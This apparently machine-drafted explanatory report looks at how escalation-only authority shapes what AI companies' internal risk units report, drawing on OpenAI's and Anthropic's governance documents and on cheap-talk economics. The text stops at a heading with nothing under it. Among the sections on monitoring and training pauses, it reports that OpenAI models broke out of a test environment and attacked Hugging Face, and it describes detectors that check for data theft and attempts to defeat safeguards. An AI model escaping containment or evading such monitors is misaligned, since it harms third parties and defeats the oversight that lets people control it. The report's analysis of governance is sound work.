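# Escalation-only authority and what internal AI risk units choose to report

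## What it means to have only the power to escalate

Companies that build the most capable AI models employ staff to find out whether a new model could do serious harm, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon. The team that does this, called a risk unit in this report, tests models, judges how dangerous they are and reports what it finds. In many companies the risk unit has escalation-only authority, which means it cannot stop a release but can take a finding to more senior people, who decide what to do.

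Bank risk managers, compliance staff, internal auditors and the inspectors general of US government agencies have worked this way for decades, reporting problems that someone else usually has the power to fix. Research on them bears on whether people who can only report a danger come to report it differently, a question AI companies now face.

### Three days before a launch

Suppose a company plans to launch a model on Thursday. Its safety policy sets a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that calls for stronger safeguards. Here the threshold is the ability to give someone with basic training in biology "substantial help" in making a dangerous virus.

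On Monday the risk unit has two results. On a written test about fixing failed laboratory experiments, the model beat the specialists the unit had hired for comparison, which the policy treats as a warning sign. In a separate trial, 20 volunteers who used the model drew up better plans than 20 who used only a search engine. The gap was modest, and luck would produce one that large about one time in six even if the model gave no help. A trial big enough to settle whether the model helps would take two weeks.

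The example is invented, but real policies leave similar room for argument. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Eight of the twelve got 10% or less for measurable risk thresholds. They relied on phrases like "meaningful uplift" without specifying how much uplift is meaningful. Some of the companies have since revised their policies. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) notes that recent models had already crossed some of the thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

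### A ladder of authority

What happens between Monday and Thursday depends on what the unit is allowed to do. Its possible powers can be ranked from weakest to strongest.

| Power | What the unit may do | The example |
|---|---|---|
| Inform | Pass on what it found, without advice | The unit puts both results in the launch file, and readers draw their own conclusions |
| Recommend | State what it thinks leaders should do | The unit advises a two-week delay, and the launch manager may ignore the advice |
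| Escalate | Take the matter to someone more senior | The chief executive hears of the results on Monday night, but the launch stays on schedule unless he or she acts |
| Co-sign | Give or refuse a signature that the launch requires | The unit's head refuses to sign, and the launch waits until the head relents or the company changes the rule |
| Hold | Stop an activity at any point until someone settles the concern | The unit stops the launch on Monday, and the chief executive may later lift the stop |
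| Veto | Forbid the launch, with no appeal inside management | The launch waits until the unit is satisfied, whatever the chief executive thinks |

The largest step on this ladder is from escalating to co-signing, because it changes what happens if nobody acts. If a unit can only escalate and the chief executive is travelling or puts off a reply, the model launches on schedule. Once the launch needs the unit's signature, any delay holds up the launch instead, so the launch team has to persuade the unit to sign.

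This matters most when the evidence is ambiguous. A unit with hold power can report that it does not know yet and take its two weeks, while a unit without it has three days to persuade a busy executive to act on evidence that would not convince a sceptic. The second unit might overstate its case to get attention, or it might stay quiet to save its credibility for a clearer case. Either way, the limit on its authority has changed what it reports before any leader has overridden its recommendation.

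A unit head's real influence can differ from their formal power. A head who can only escalate may stop a launch with a phone call if the chief executive trusts them, while a head with a veto may never use it if the chief executive sets their pay and can dismiss them. The reporting line therefore matters too, meaning who appoints, pays and assesses the head, and who receives the unit's reports.

Outsiders also often find it hard to tell which powers a unit has. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, while Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions together with the chief executive. But across the twelve policies, Stelling and colleagues often could not establish who had the final decision or a veto.

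### The three lines

Large companies commonly divide risk management among three groups, known as the three lines. The first line makes and sells the products and owns the risks that come with them. The second line consists of specialists, such as risk managers and compliance staff, who help the first line manage its risks and check and challenge how it does so. The third line is internal audit, which examines everyone else's work and reports to the board of directors.

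The three lines model probably dates from the late 1990s or early 2000s (Schuett, 2022, *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*). It spread after the financial crisis of 2007–2008, when regulators began to recommend it. In a 2015 survey of internal audit professionals in 166 countries, three quarters of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international body, maintains the standard version and published the current text on 8 July 2026 (IIA, 2026, *Statements of Position*). Mims (2026), in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, reports that the core structure is unchanged.

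Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, applied the scheme to AI companies. Research leads and product managers belong in the first line because they build the models. Risk managers belong in the second, as do legal and compliance teams, but only "if they do not have any decision power". By that test, a risk unit with escalation-only authority clearly belongs in the second line, because it advises and challenges while others decide. It differs from internal audit in that it reports to managers and often works closely with the people whose model it is judging.

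The division between first and second lines is less clear in practice. Schuett observed that safety, ethics and policy teams rarely see themselves as responsible for risk management, and argued that companies should generally avoid giving them second-line duties. The same team may also design a model's safeguards and then report on whether they are good enough. Job titles do not settle which line a role belongs to, and Stelling and colleagues could not tell from Anthropic's policy whether the Responsible Scaling Officer was a first-line decision-maker or a second-line adviser.

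Having no decision power is a handicap, but the IIA's earlier position paper on the model, from 2020, also presents it as a protection for auditors. Someone who has approved a launch has a reason to defend it afterwards, so internal auditors take no management decisions and decline to give assurance on activities they have recently run. In exchange, they get backing from the board, which hires and fires the chief audit executive, approves the audit plan and meets the auditors without managers present. A second-line unit can lack decision power, as auditors do, without having any of these safeguards. Its head may have a direct line to the board, as chief risk officers in banks often do, but the IIA still describes second-line roles as "never fully independent from management".

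Marks argues in *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function* that risk managers support decisions, much as financial analysts do, and that few of them provide assurance. A good report from a unit that exists to help the chief executive decide is one the chief executive finds useful, whereas a unit that exists to assure the board may need to report things the chief executive would rather it didn't. A unit that hasn't settled which purpose it serves will have trouble knowing how blunt to be.

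There is little evidence that the three lines model reduces risk. Schuett looked for good studies of the whole model and found none. The nearest evidence covers only internal audit. In a survey of 37 heads of internal audit at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited units. The sample was small, and the survey measured only what managers believed. Schuett also cites a criticism from research on banks that second-line staff may not realise they see only what the business chooses to show them. Leaders have the same problem with the risk unit, because they see what it chooses to show them.

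### Four jobs to compare

Since so little research looks inside AI companies, most of the evidence has to come from people in similar positions elsewhere.

A chief risk officer (CRO) heads risk management at a bank or other company and is responsible for the whole process of finding and limiting risks, usually reporting to the chief executive and the board's risk committee. A compliance officer works out what laws and rules require of the company and checks whether staff follow them. An internal auditor tests whether the company's controls and risk management work. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) distinguishes this role from in-house audits in general, because the internal audit function is independent of senior management and reports to the board. An inspector general (IG) audits and investigates a US government agency from inside it, under statutory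 powers that company staff lack. An IG can recommend changes but not order them.

These comparisons are fair because the people in these jobs look for trouble inside the organisation that employs them. They depend on colleagues for information, and their findings can cause a superior to lose money, time or reputation. Some CROs can block a transaction and others can only advise, so researchers can study whether the difference matters. Even the most independent of them feel pressure from above, and Schuett warns that senior management can capture internal audit.

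The comparison has three weaknesses, one of which is measurement. A bank's risk managers have long-established ways to measure a loan portfolio, while the science of testing AI models is young. None of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored above 10% for measurable standards on safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to get round them.

Legal duties differ too. Bank regulators can demand to see how a bank manages its risks, and IGs work under a statute. Most AI companies' safety policies began as voluntary promises, but that is changing. California's SB-53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own published policy, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is still unclear. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for complying with the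 EU's AI Act, asks companies to assign two jobs that resemble the second and third lines: supporting and monitoring the management of severe risks, and assuring the board, or a similar independent body, that this management is adequate.

AI risk units also lack base rates, meaning figures for how often a given warning turns out to be right. Lenders know roughly what share of loans of a certain type will fail. Nobody has a comparable figure for models that beat specialists on a laboratory test, and nobody wants to collect one for the worst harms, because those harms would have to happen first. A bank's losses will eventually expose a report that made a bad portfolio look safe, but a softened report on an AI model may never be proved wrong.

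This suggests that an AI risk unit has more room to slant its reports than a bank's risk unit does, so evidence from banks might understate the problem. But it could also overstate it, because people who join a safety team out of fear of these harms may be harder to quiet than the average compliance officer.

### What to look for, and why silence is hard to see

Authority could affect a report in several ways, which should be kept separate because they call for different evidence. A unit flags a finding when it reports it upward as a concern that needs a decision. In the example, the unit might flag the volunteer trial on Monday night or list it among forty other results in an appendix. The unit discloses the trial in both cases, but it asks someone to act only when it flags the trial.

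Framing is the choice of wording, emphasis, comparison and order. "We cannot rule out that the model has crossed the threshold" and "we found no statistically significant evidence that it has" both accurately describe the results from the same 40 volunteers. A chief executive who reads the first on Monday night will probably ask what it would take to rule it out, while the second prompts no question.

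Self-censorship means holding back a judgment or request without being told to, or softening a finding because of the reaction one expects. An analyst may privately put the chance that the model has crossed the threshold at 40% but write only that the results are mixed. The head of the unit may want the two-week delay but not ask for it, expecting a refusal.

When a unit flags a finding, the finding and its wording are on record, but a withheld finding usually leaves no trace. If the launch file contains no warning, the model may be safe, the unit may have missed the danger, or somebody may have seen it and kept quiet, and outsiders can't tell which. The cases that become public are a poor sample, since they tend to involve a leak, a resignation or a disaster. Published policies help little because they record what a company has promised, not how its staff behave.

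The European Commission counts active use of internal reporting channels as one indicator of a healthy risk culture. This indicator is ambiguous, because the level of use could also reflect how many problems the company has.

Researchers have found some ways around this. In an experiment, they can plant the bad news themselves, so they know exactly what each participant could have reported and can count what was passed on. They can also vary the participant's authority while holding everything else fixed. These experiments are less realistic, however, because a student who stands to lose a few dollars has much less at stake than an evaluator whose career is at risk.

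In anonymous surveys, people in real jobs can say directly whether they have held something back. Their answers depend on memory and candour, and staff who stay quiet at work may stay quiet in a survey too. The European Commission nonetheless lists such surveys as a way for AI companies to check whether employees feel able to raise concerns.

Comparing a draft with the final version shows what changed and sometimes who changed it. It would show an editor's change from "may have crossed the threshold" to "remains below the threshold", but not the analyst's 40%, which was never in the draft.

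Official inquiries can get closest to what staff privately thought, because investigators with subpoena power can read the emails and messages in which staff told each other what they did not tell their superiors. But inquiries nearly always begin after something has gone badly wrong, so they rarely examine cases where staff kept quiet and no harm followed.

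## Who decides at the AI companies, according to their own documents

OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a policy that sets out who examines a dangerous finding and who decides what to do about it. At both companies, the staff who test a model write up their results and pass them on. Higher up, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) only advises, whereas Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) shares the decision with the chief executive.

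Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Microsoft may make these decisions differently, so their arrangements can't be inferred from OpenAI's and Anthropic's. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists internal and external oversight among the elements that such policies share, but adds that each policy is unique.

### How a finding travels at OpenAI

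OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds for each of three kinds of dangerous ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at the "High" threshold makes an existing route to severe harm significantly more dangerous, while a model at the "Critical" threshold could open a new route. The framework defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

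Before a launch, staff run automated tests. For each test, OpenAI has set a score in advance that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. Staff compile the scores in a Capabilities Report, add anything that affects how to interpret them, and submit the report to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a group of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The SAG can conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed a threshold. It can also recommend a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an assessment by outside evaluators.

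If the model has crossed a threshold, a second document, the Safeguards Report, describes how the harm could occur, the safeguards against each route to it, the evidence that those safeguards work, and the residual risk, which is the risk that remains with them in place. The SAG can then recommend the launch, ask for more testing of the safeguards, or find them inadequate and propose other measures.

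Every recommendation goes to "OpenAI Leadership", which means the chief executive or someone they designate. Leadership decides whether to launch and accepts any residual risk on the company's behalf. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review those decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse them or order a different course.

Leadership can also decide without the SAG's participation. OpenAI explains that the SAG has no ability to "filibuster", so it cannot block a launch by delaying its recommendation. In the earlier example, if the SAG received the two results from Monday and asked for the two-week trial, leadership could wait for the trial's result or launch on Thursday without it.

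The framework also instructs the SAG to recommend steps that are "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. This is sensible up to a point, since a company can't stop everything whenever a test gives an odd result, and leaders will more readily accept a narrow request than a sweeping one. But a member who favours a two-week delay has to explain why something smaller, such as limiting who can use the model, wouldn't do. The framework doesn't instruct leaders to explain to the SAG why they rejected its advice.

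Leaders also choose the SAG's members and its chair. Members serve one-year terms, which leadership may renew. The chair, whose role OpenAI expects to rotate, makes any final decision the group needs. OpenAI says the short terms are meant to balance continuity with fresh perspectives. But the people who want to launch a model also choose who reviews it, and can replace a reviewer within a year without dismissing anyone. How much this matters depends on who the members are. A senior leader with a secure position may speak bluntly whatever the length of the term, but may also have their own product waiting for approval.

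The SAG has more say over what OpenAI examines than over how OpenAI acts on the results. It approves the threat models, which are descriptions of how a given harm could happen. When staff cannot tell whether the framework covers a model, the SAG makes the final decision. It also decides when to request a deep dive on a model that may be near a Critical threshold.

At the Critical threshold, the framework calls for a halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, but somebody still has to judge that a model has reached the threshold. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that an upcoming model, Astra, may meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI dates this determination to 7 August but does not attribute it to the SAG or to anyone else. The company paused some training and continued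 some work on Astra under stricter security. The rule left OpenAI to judge what "may" meant and which work could continue.

### What the later documents changed

OpenAI's decision chain dates from April 2025. In May 2026, the company published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet California's AI law and the EU's code of practice. The new document refers readers to the older Preparedness Framework for details of how the company decides on launches. OpenAI (2026) announced the new document and described the Preparedness Framework as still "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

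The newer framework adds a second board, that of OpenAI Ireland Limited, which provides the company's models in the EU. Its directors oversee severe risks for EU purposes. OpenAI also commits to writing down why it considers a model's risks acceptable. Recommendations from the SAG and from external experts inform that justification "as available and appropriate". It isn't clear whether this phrase applies to the SAG or only to the external experts. If it applies to the SAG, OpenAI could complete the justification without the SAG's view, which would be consistent with the rule against filibusters.

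OpenAI also commits not to deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels unless further safeguards bring the risk down. But under the Preparedness Framework, leadership accepts residual risk, so the people the limit is meant to restrain also make the final decision on whether a model is within it.

In August 2026 OpenAI promised to revise the Preparedness Framework to bring safeguards together across training and deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November 2026, organises safeguards by stage: sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring once staff use a model internally, and protection against misuse after release. A chain built around launch decisions suits this approach less well, because some of the danger now arises before anyone proposes a launch.

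The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a scorecard from a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, urges OpenAI to remove leadership's ability to override the SAG. That would make the group's advice close to a veto. But if nothing else changed, leadership would still choose the group's members each year, and a chief executive who can't overrule the group has more reason to care who is on it.

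### The dispute over the Preparedness team

The SAG depends on other people for the reports it reads. OpenAI (2023) formed both the SAG and a dedicated Preparedness team when it introduced the first, "beta" version of its framework. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed the report and noted that some weeks earlier OpenAI's own models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

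An OpenAI spokesperson told Constantin's outlet, The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The Next Web conceded that it should have asked the company before publishing. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report.

Both sides agree that senior staff now lead the work subject by subject. OpenAI listed research leads for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, all of whom report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The two sides still disagree about whether these people form a team in any useful sense. Constantin wrote that no single team had the whole picture any more.

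If Constantin is right, the change affects what the company can notice. For example, a model might fall just short of the warning score in both biology and hacking. Each lead would see one near miss, and only Jain or the SAG would be in a position to see both. On the other hand, specialists who work inside research teams may hear about a problem sooner than a separate unit would. The old team also had its own conflict of interest, since it both assessed the risks and designed the ways to contain them.

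On paper, the decision chain doesn't depend on the outcome, because the Preparedness Framework pairs the SAG with "the safety organization leader", whoever that is, and doesn't require a Preparedness team for any decision. The one unresolved detail is the title of Head of Preparedness. The *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 lists that role among those who may propose changes to the framework, but OpenAI's August statement mentions only the subject leads and Jain.

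### Anthropic's two signatures

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, is built around a Risk Report that the company publishes every three to six months. Each report covers Anthropic's released models and its riskier internal ones. It sets out the dangers, the safeguards and the company's reasons for thinking that the benefits justify the remaining risk.

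Anthropic's own experts assess the risks and draft the report. Other staff then review it for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence, and the drafters may use their comments to improve it. The report goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), along with the internal comments and any outside feedback. Those two decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for developing or launching models. They must then promptly send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body of trustees that elects part of the board.

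At Anthropic, an evaluator who finds a draft too optimistic can write a comment, and the comment should reach the trustees even if the drafters change nothing. OpenAI undertakes to document reports to the SAG and the SAG's decision and reasoning, but it doesn't promise that the chief executive or the board will see what a dissenting member or an unhappy tester thought. Anthropic's arrangement might lead some staff to write more freely, though others might be more careful because the chief executive will read their comments before the trustees do. Anthropic's policy leaves open whether the board receives the original comments or a summary, and whether names are attached.

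At Anthropic, the experts who draft the report don't sign it. On the ladder of authority, they recommend and the RSO co-signs. An evaluator there therefore has escalation-only authority, much like one at OpenAI, but needs to persuade only one of two people to withhold approval.

It therefore matters who the RSO is, but the policy describes them only as "a designated member of staff". It does not name the person or specify who appoints them, how long they serve or what else they may run. The RSO may be senior, because staff can report a breach of the policy to an executive who does not report to the RSO, which suggests that some executives might. An RSO who also ran research would be approving their own department's work. Having no other job would avoid that conflict, but the RSO might then know less about the models and have less influence with the chief executive.

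The RSO carries out the policy, oversees the resources for it, proposes changes to it, approves launches under it and interprets it when the wording is unclear. The role combines deciding and advising, which helps to explain why Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the RSO was a decision-maker or an adviser.

The policy also has no procedure for resolving a disagreement between the two signatories, and no rule about whether work continues in the meantime. It seems to require both to approve, so a refusal by the RSO would stop the plan. But if the chief executive can replace the RSO, the second signature offers less protection than it appears to.

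### Launches between reports

Anthropic publishes Risk Reports on a schedule rather than with each new model, so a launch will usually fall between two reports. To cover these gaps, it promises a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public. For a model it uses only internally, it must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds.

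Under the policy, the procedure for Risk Reports doesn't apply to these separate analyses, so staff don't have to comment on them and the chief executive doesn't have to pass comments to the board. The RSO must still approve "relevant" launch decisions, but the RSO also interprets the policy and so presumably decides which decisions are relevant. A later Risk Report must discuss how Anthropic decided on certain internal deployments made in the interval, though by then the models will have been in use for weeks or months.

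Anthropic has also set up some review outside the policy's main procedure. Its *Risk Report* (2026), from August, has a section on the review done before a model is used internally. In another section, Claude, the company's own AI model, reviews the assessment of whether models like itself might be dangerous.

The July version of the policy also changed who sees the full report. Anthropic had previously promised to share an unredacted copy with all staff who had regular clearance. It now promises one to at least 200 employees and a lightly redacted copy to the rest, saying that some of the material is highly sensitive and that it employs many more people than before. Two hundred readers is still a large audience for such a document, and any of them may notice that a concern raised in testing is missing from the report. An evaluator outside that group will find it harder to check what became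 of a finding.

### When the argument rests on rivals

Both companies' policies let them defend a risky launch by arguing that competitors' models already create much of the same danger. Anthropic calls this marginal risk analysis. When it plays "a major role" in a decision to go ahead, the board and the LTBT must explicitly approve the Risk Report, in addition to the usual approval by the chief executive and the RSO.

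This is the clearest case in either company's documents where people outside management have to approve a decision beforehand. The extra check makes sense here because the argument is always tempting and gets stronger as competitors get more reckless. Its weak point is that someone has to decide whether the argument played a major or a minor role, and the RSO, who would otherwise be one of only two signatories, interprets the policy. The board and the trustees receive the report in any case and could object if they thought the role had been misjudged, but by then the decision would already have been made without them.

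OpenAI sets conditions for acting on the same argument but doesn't require anyone's additional approval. Under the Preparedness Framework, it may relax its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that a competitor has released a High or Critical model without comparable protection. It must also judge that doing so won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's. The public acknowledgement gives outsiders a chance to react, unlike Anthropic's internal approval, although Anthropic must also explain in its Risk Report how comparisons with competitors affected its assessment.

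The signatures now matter more at Anthropic because in February 2026 the company dropped its commitment to meet fixed safety standards regardless of what its competitors do. It still promises to delay development in two situations that depend on competitors, for example when it has a clear lead with a highly capable model. Any other delay is optional. Anthropic (2026) stressed in an April update that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate. In *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Eadicicco (2026) reported that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models in November. The Future of Life Institute wants the earlier pause commitments restored. Without them, an evaluator who wants a delay can less often cite a rule that requires one, and has to persuade the chief executive or the RSO.

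### Thirty minutes to clear an alert

OpenAI has given some of its operating teams a power over training that the SAG does not have over launches. It introduced this rule after the attack on Hugging Face and described it in the August 2026 post on pacing.

At OpenAI, small detectors inspect a model's internal activity each time it produces a piece of text and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated systems. These examine the model's actions and reasoning for signs of unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour or attempts to defeat safeguards. If they find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can "conclusively determine" within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

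The 30-minute rule reverses the effect that an ambiguous result has before a launch. Doubt leads to a pause, and the people who want to continue need the evidence. The paged teams don't have to make their case to the chief executive first, so they have full hold power.

This power is narrow. OpenAI applies the monitoring to training and evaluations in which models above a certain level of ability use tools, and to all such use of Astra, its most worrying model at the time. The rule does not cover decisions to release models to the public. Only an alert from the monitoring system triggers the rule, so an evaluator who is uneasy about something the system missed can't use it. The post also doesn't specify who may restart the work. The wording leaves a little room for discretion, too. OpenAI wrote that the teams "are expected to" pause, while Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for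 two weeks* (2026) described procedures that call for an immediate pause.

A company has practical reasons to hand over this power before any power over launches. Pausing one training run is expensive, but it disappoints no customers. A rule that stops work until a doubt is resolved is also easier to accept when the doubt is brief. Staff can often settle within hours whether a model really tried to break into another system, while the question in the biology example would take two weeks and might still end in an argument.

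OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that the company built to make such pauses quick. The system is connected to every research job in which a model produces output, and it halts that output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. OpenAI also designed it to stop the output if the system itself fails. Its usefulness still depends on whether the people authorized to stop or pause a job are willing to do so.

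OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, would bring the same principle closer to the large decisions. It argues that the company should require structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. The documentation is modeled on the safety case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to operate. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. OpenAI calls the full version an aspiration and is still writing the framework. If it becomes a firm requirement, training will wait until the case is ready, and the person who accepts or rejects the case will hold something like a co-signature. Its value will depend on whether that person is independent of the training team.

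### Where each role stands

The two companies don't each occupy a single rung of the ladder, because different people inside them have different powers.

| Role | Power | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI staff who test models | Inform | The SAG decides what to recommend on the basis of their report |
| OpenAI's SAG | Recommend and escalate | Leadership may reject its advice or decide without it |
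| OpenAI's paged teams | Hold | Covers only monitored activity with an alert they can't clear in 30 minutes |
| OpenAI's board | Reverse a decision | The framework does not require its approval before a launch |
| Anthropic experts who draft Risk Reports | Recommend | The chief executive and the RSO decide |
| Anthropic's RSO | Co-sign | The policy has no procedure for a split with the chief executive |
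| Anthropic's board and LTBT | Receive the decision afterwards; co-sign if the case rests largely on rivals | The policy leaves the trigger to interpretation |

No one in the table has a strict veto over launches. The RSO comes closest, but is an executive, not a tester. For the people who run the evaluations, the two companies are more alike than their policies first suggest. Those people write their reports for the SAG or the RSO. The RSO, who can withhold a signature, may want different things from a report than the SAG, which has to persuade someone else.

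### What the companies keep to themselves

Neither company promises to publish how often its leaders have gone against the advice they received. OpenAI promises to publish its test results and its reasoning for a major launch, with redactions where necessary, but the reasoning doesn't have to include what the SAG recommended. Employees can ask for a summary of the SAG's recommendation, subject to limits for highly sensitive information, so they may be able to spot an override that the public can't.

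Anthropic's policy requires it to explain publicly why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks, and to flag any redactions in its reports. Anthropic does not promise to publish the internal comments that go to the board, or to disclose whether the chief executive and the RSO disagreed. The policy also provides for outside reviewers in some circumstances, and for a third party to check roughly once a year whether Anthropic followed its procedures, though this check does not assess whether its decisions were good.

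Neither policy calls for publishing minutes, votes or a count of dissents. If OpenAI's SAG is divided, its chair can decide, and the framework does not require the chair to tell leadership that some members disagreed. The chief executive could then receive a recommendation to launch without learning that nearly half the group had wanted to wait.

A published count of overrides would help, but it would be hard to interpret. If OpenAI disclosed that its leaders had never rejected a recommendation from the SAG, that could mean they took every warning seriously, or that the SAG had learned which recommendations they would accept and stopped making the others.

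## Why an adviser without a veto may shade its reports

A group that recommends only what its leaders will accept need not be dishonest or timid. Since the early 1980s, economists have built mathematical models of advisers who know something a decision-maker doesn't. In these models, sensible advisers exaggerate, soften or say nothing for ordinary reasons, but the predictions differ on which of these an adviser without power will do.

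### When a warning is worth the trouble

Take an invented illustration. A risk unit has a result that might point to a real danger, and it flags the result when

p(qL + rs) > c

The unit believes the danger is real with probability p. If it flags a real danger, leaders act with probability q and avert a harm of size L. If it keeps quiet about a real danger, there is a probability r that somebody finds out later and the unit suffers a penalty s. Flagging any danger, real or not, loses the unit c in time, goodwill and credibility. Here c is 1 and L is 20, so averting the harm matters twenty times as much to the unit as what it loses by flagging.

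| Chance that leaders act (q) | Expected penalty for silence (rs) | The unit flags dangers more likely than |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 5% |
| 25% | 0 | 20% |
| 25% | 15 | 5% |
| 25% | 45 | 2% |

Suppose a unit with hold power flags any risk with more than a 5% chance of being real, because it can be sure of action. If it lacked that power and leaders acted on one warning in four, it would keep quiet about any risk below 20%. It would do this without being told to, because a warning about a 10% risk would be too unlikely to achieve anything to be worth raising.

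Fear of exposure, by contrast, makes the unit report more. If the penalty is 50 and the chance of discovery is 30%, the expected penalty, rs, is 15 and the reporting threshold returns to 5%. If the chance of discovery is 90%, rs is 45 and the threshold drops to 2%, so the unit flags even results that are almost certainly harmless. A unit without a veto can therefore either stay silent or over-report. Fear of fines may be why some banks report so many innocent transactions.

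Two units that both flag at 5% may still write different reports. The unit with hold power flags to stop the harm. For the unit without hold power, 15 of the 20 points in favour of flagging come from protecting itself, and a dated email protects the unit about as well as a phone call that persuades someone.

AI companies are probably nearer the end of the range where analysts stay quiet, because a softened report on a model may never be exposed as a mistake, which keeps r low. But analysts will still report a danger they consider likely enough. An analyst who privately put the chance of danger at 40% would flag it in all four cases. With no penalty for silence, that analyst would keep quiet only if leaders acted on fewer than one warning in eight.

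### Advice from someone who wants more caution

A real unit also chooses how alarming to make its report, and leaders take that into account. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes how much information gets through when the adviser and the decision-maker want somewhat different things. It models what economists call cheap talk, where the adviser's message doesn't directly affect either side's payoff and the decision-maker can't check it.

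Suppose danger runs from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The chief executive wants a level of precaution equal to the danger. The unit wants 0.1 more, and both sides know this. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the precaution it wants and the precaution chosen.

The unit can't credibly report exact numbers here. If the chief executive believed the numbers, a unit that found a danger of 0.5 would report 0.6. The chief executive would learn to subtract 0.1, the unit would add more to compensate, and the numbers would become meaningless. Crawford and Sobel showed that the adviser in effect reports only which range the true value falls in.

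With a bias of 0.1, the unit can credibly send at most two distinct messages. It reports "low" when the danger is below 0.3 and "high" when it is above. After "low" the chief executive chooses precaution of 0.15, the middle of that range, and after "high" chooses 0.65. At a danger of exactly 0.3, the unit would like precaution of 0.4. Both 0.15 and 0.65 are 0.25 away from that, so it is indifferent between them. At 0.29 it would like 0.39, which is closer to 0.15, so it reports "low". At 0.31 it would like 0.41, which is closer to 0.65, so it reports "high".

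Under the general rule in Wolitzky's MIT lecture slides, *Cheap Talk* (2024), each range must be wider than the one below it by four times the bias. In this example the difference is 0.4, so ranges of 0.3 and 0.7 fit. Three ranges don't, because the upper two alone would need more than 1.2 on a scale of length 1. As the bias grows, the "low" range shrinks, and at 0.25 it disappears. From that point, the unit's reports can't change the chief executive's choice, which is always 0.5. Dean's slides, also called *Cheap Talk* (2017), give a condition under which even three messages require a bias below one twelfth. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects errors in the original proof, but the theorem still holds.

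This vagueness does the most harm when the danger is greatest. The unit sends the same report for a danger of 0.35 as for one of 0.95, and the chief executive responds to both with a precaution of 0.65, which is too much for the first and too little for the second. The average precaution is still 0.5, the same as if the chief executive knew the truth, so the unit gains no extra caution overall. A unit known to favour caution can be fairly precise when it reports that a model is safe, but its alarms are vague. If the unit leans towards launching instead, the split is at 0.7 and its reassurances are vague.

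The unit may also stop looking for details it can't convey. Pei (2015), in *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition*, studied a version of the model where the adviser chooses how much to learn, and found that an adviser who would otherwise withhold findings studies the problem less closely instead. A unit whose reports can only mean "low" or "high" has little reason to run a test that separates 0.6 from 0.9. If it skips the test, its files will contain no suppressed result for anyone to find.

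*Leveraging private information when interests diverge* (Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof, 2026) reports a laboratory experiment in which people's messages were more honest and informative than the simplest version of the theory predicts. Participants played managers, who chose among three projects, and workers, who alone knew which of four situations applied. In three situations, the same project was best for both. In the fourth, the manager's favourite paid 120 to the manager and 10 to the worker, the worker's favourite paid the reverse, and a compromise paid 80 to each. Workers almost always told the truth when interests matched, and they distorted their messages mainly when interests clashed.

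Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof think a modest share of trusting managers may explain this, because such managers give even calculating workers a reason to keep reporting honestly. Some people also dislike lying, and Kartik (2009) added this to the theory in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*. If risk units behave like these workers, most of their reports will be reliable, and they will shade mainly in the few cases where they and their leaders disagree.

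### Reports that fit what the boss already thinks

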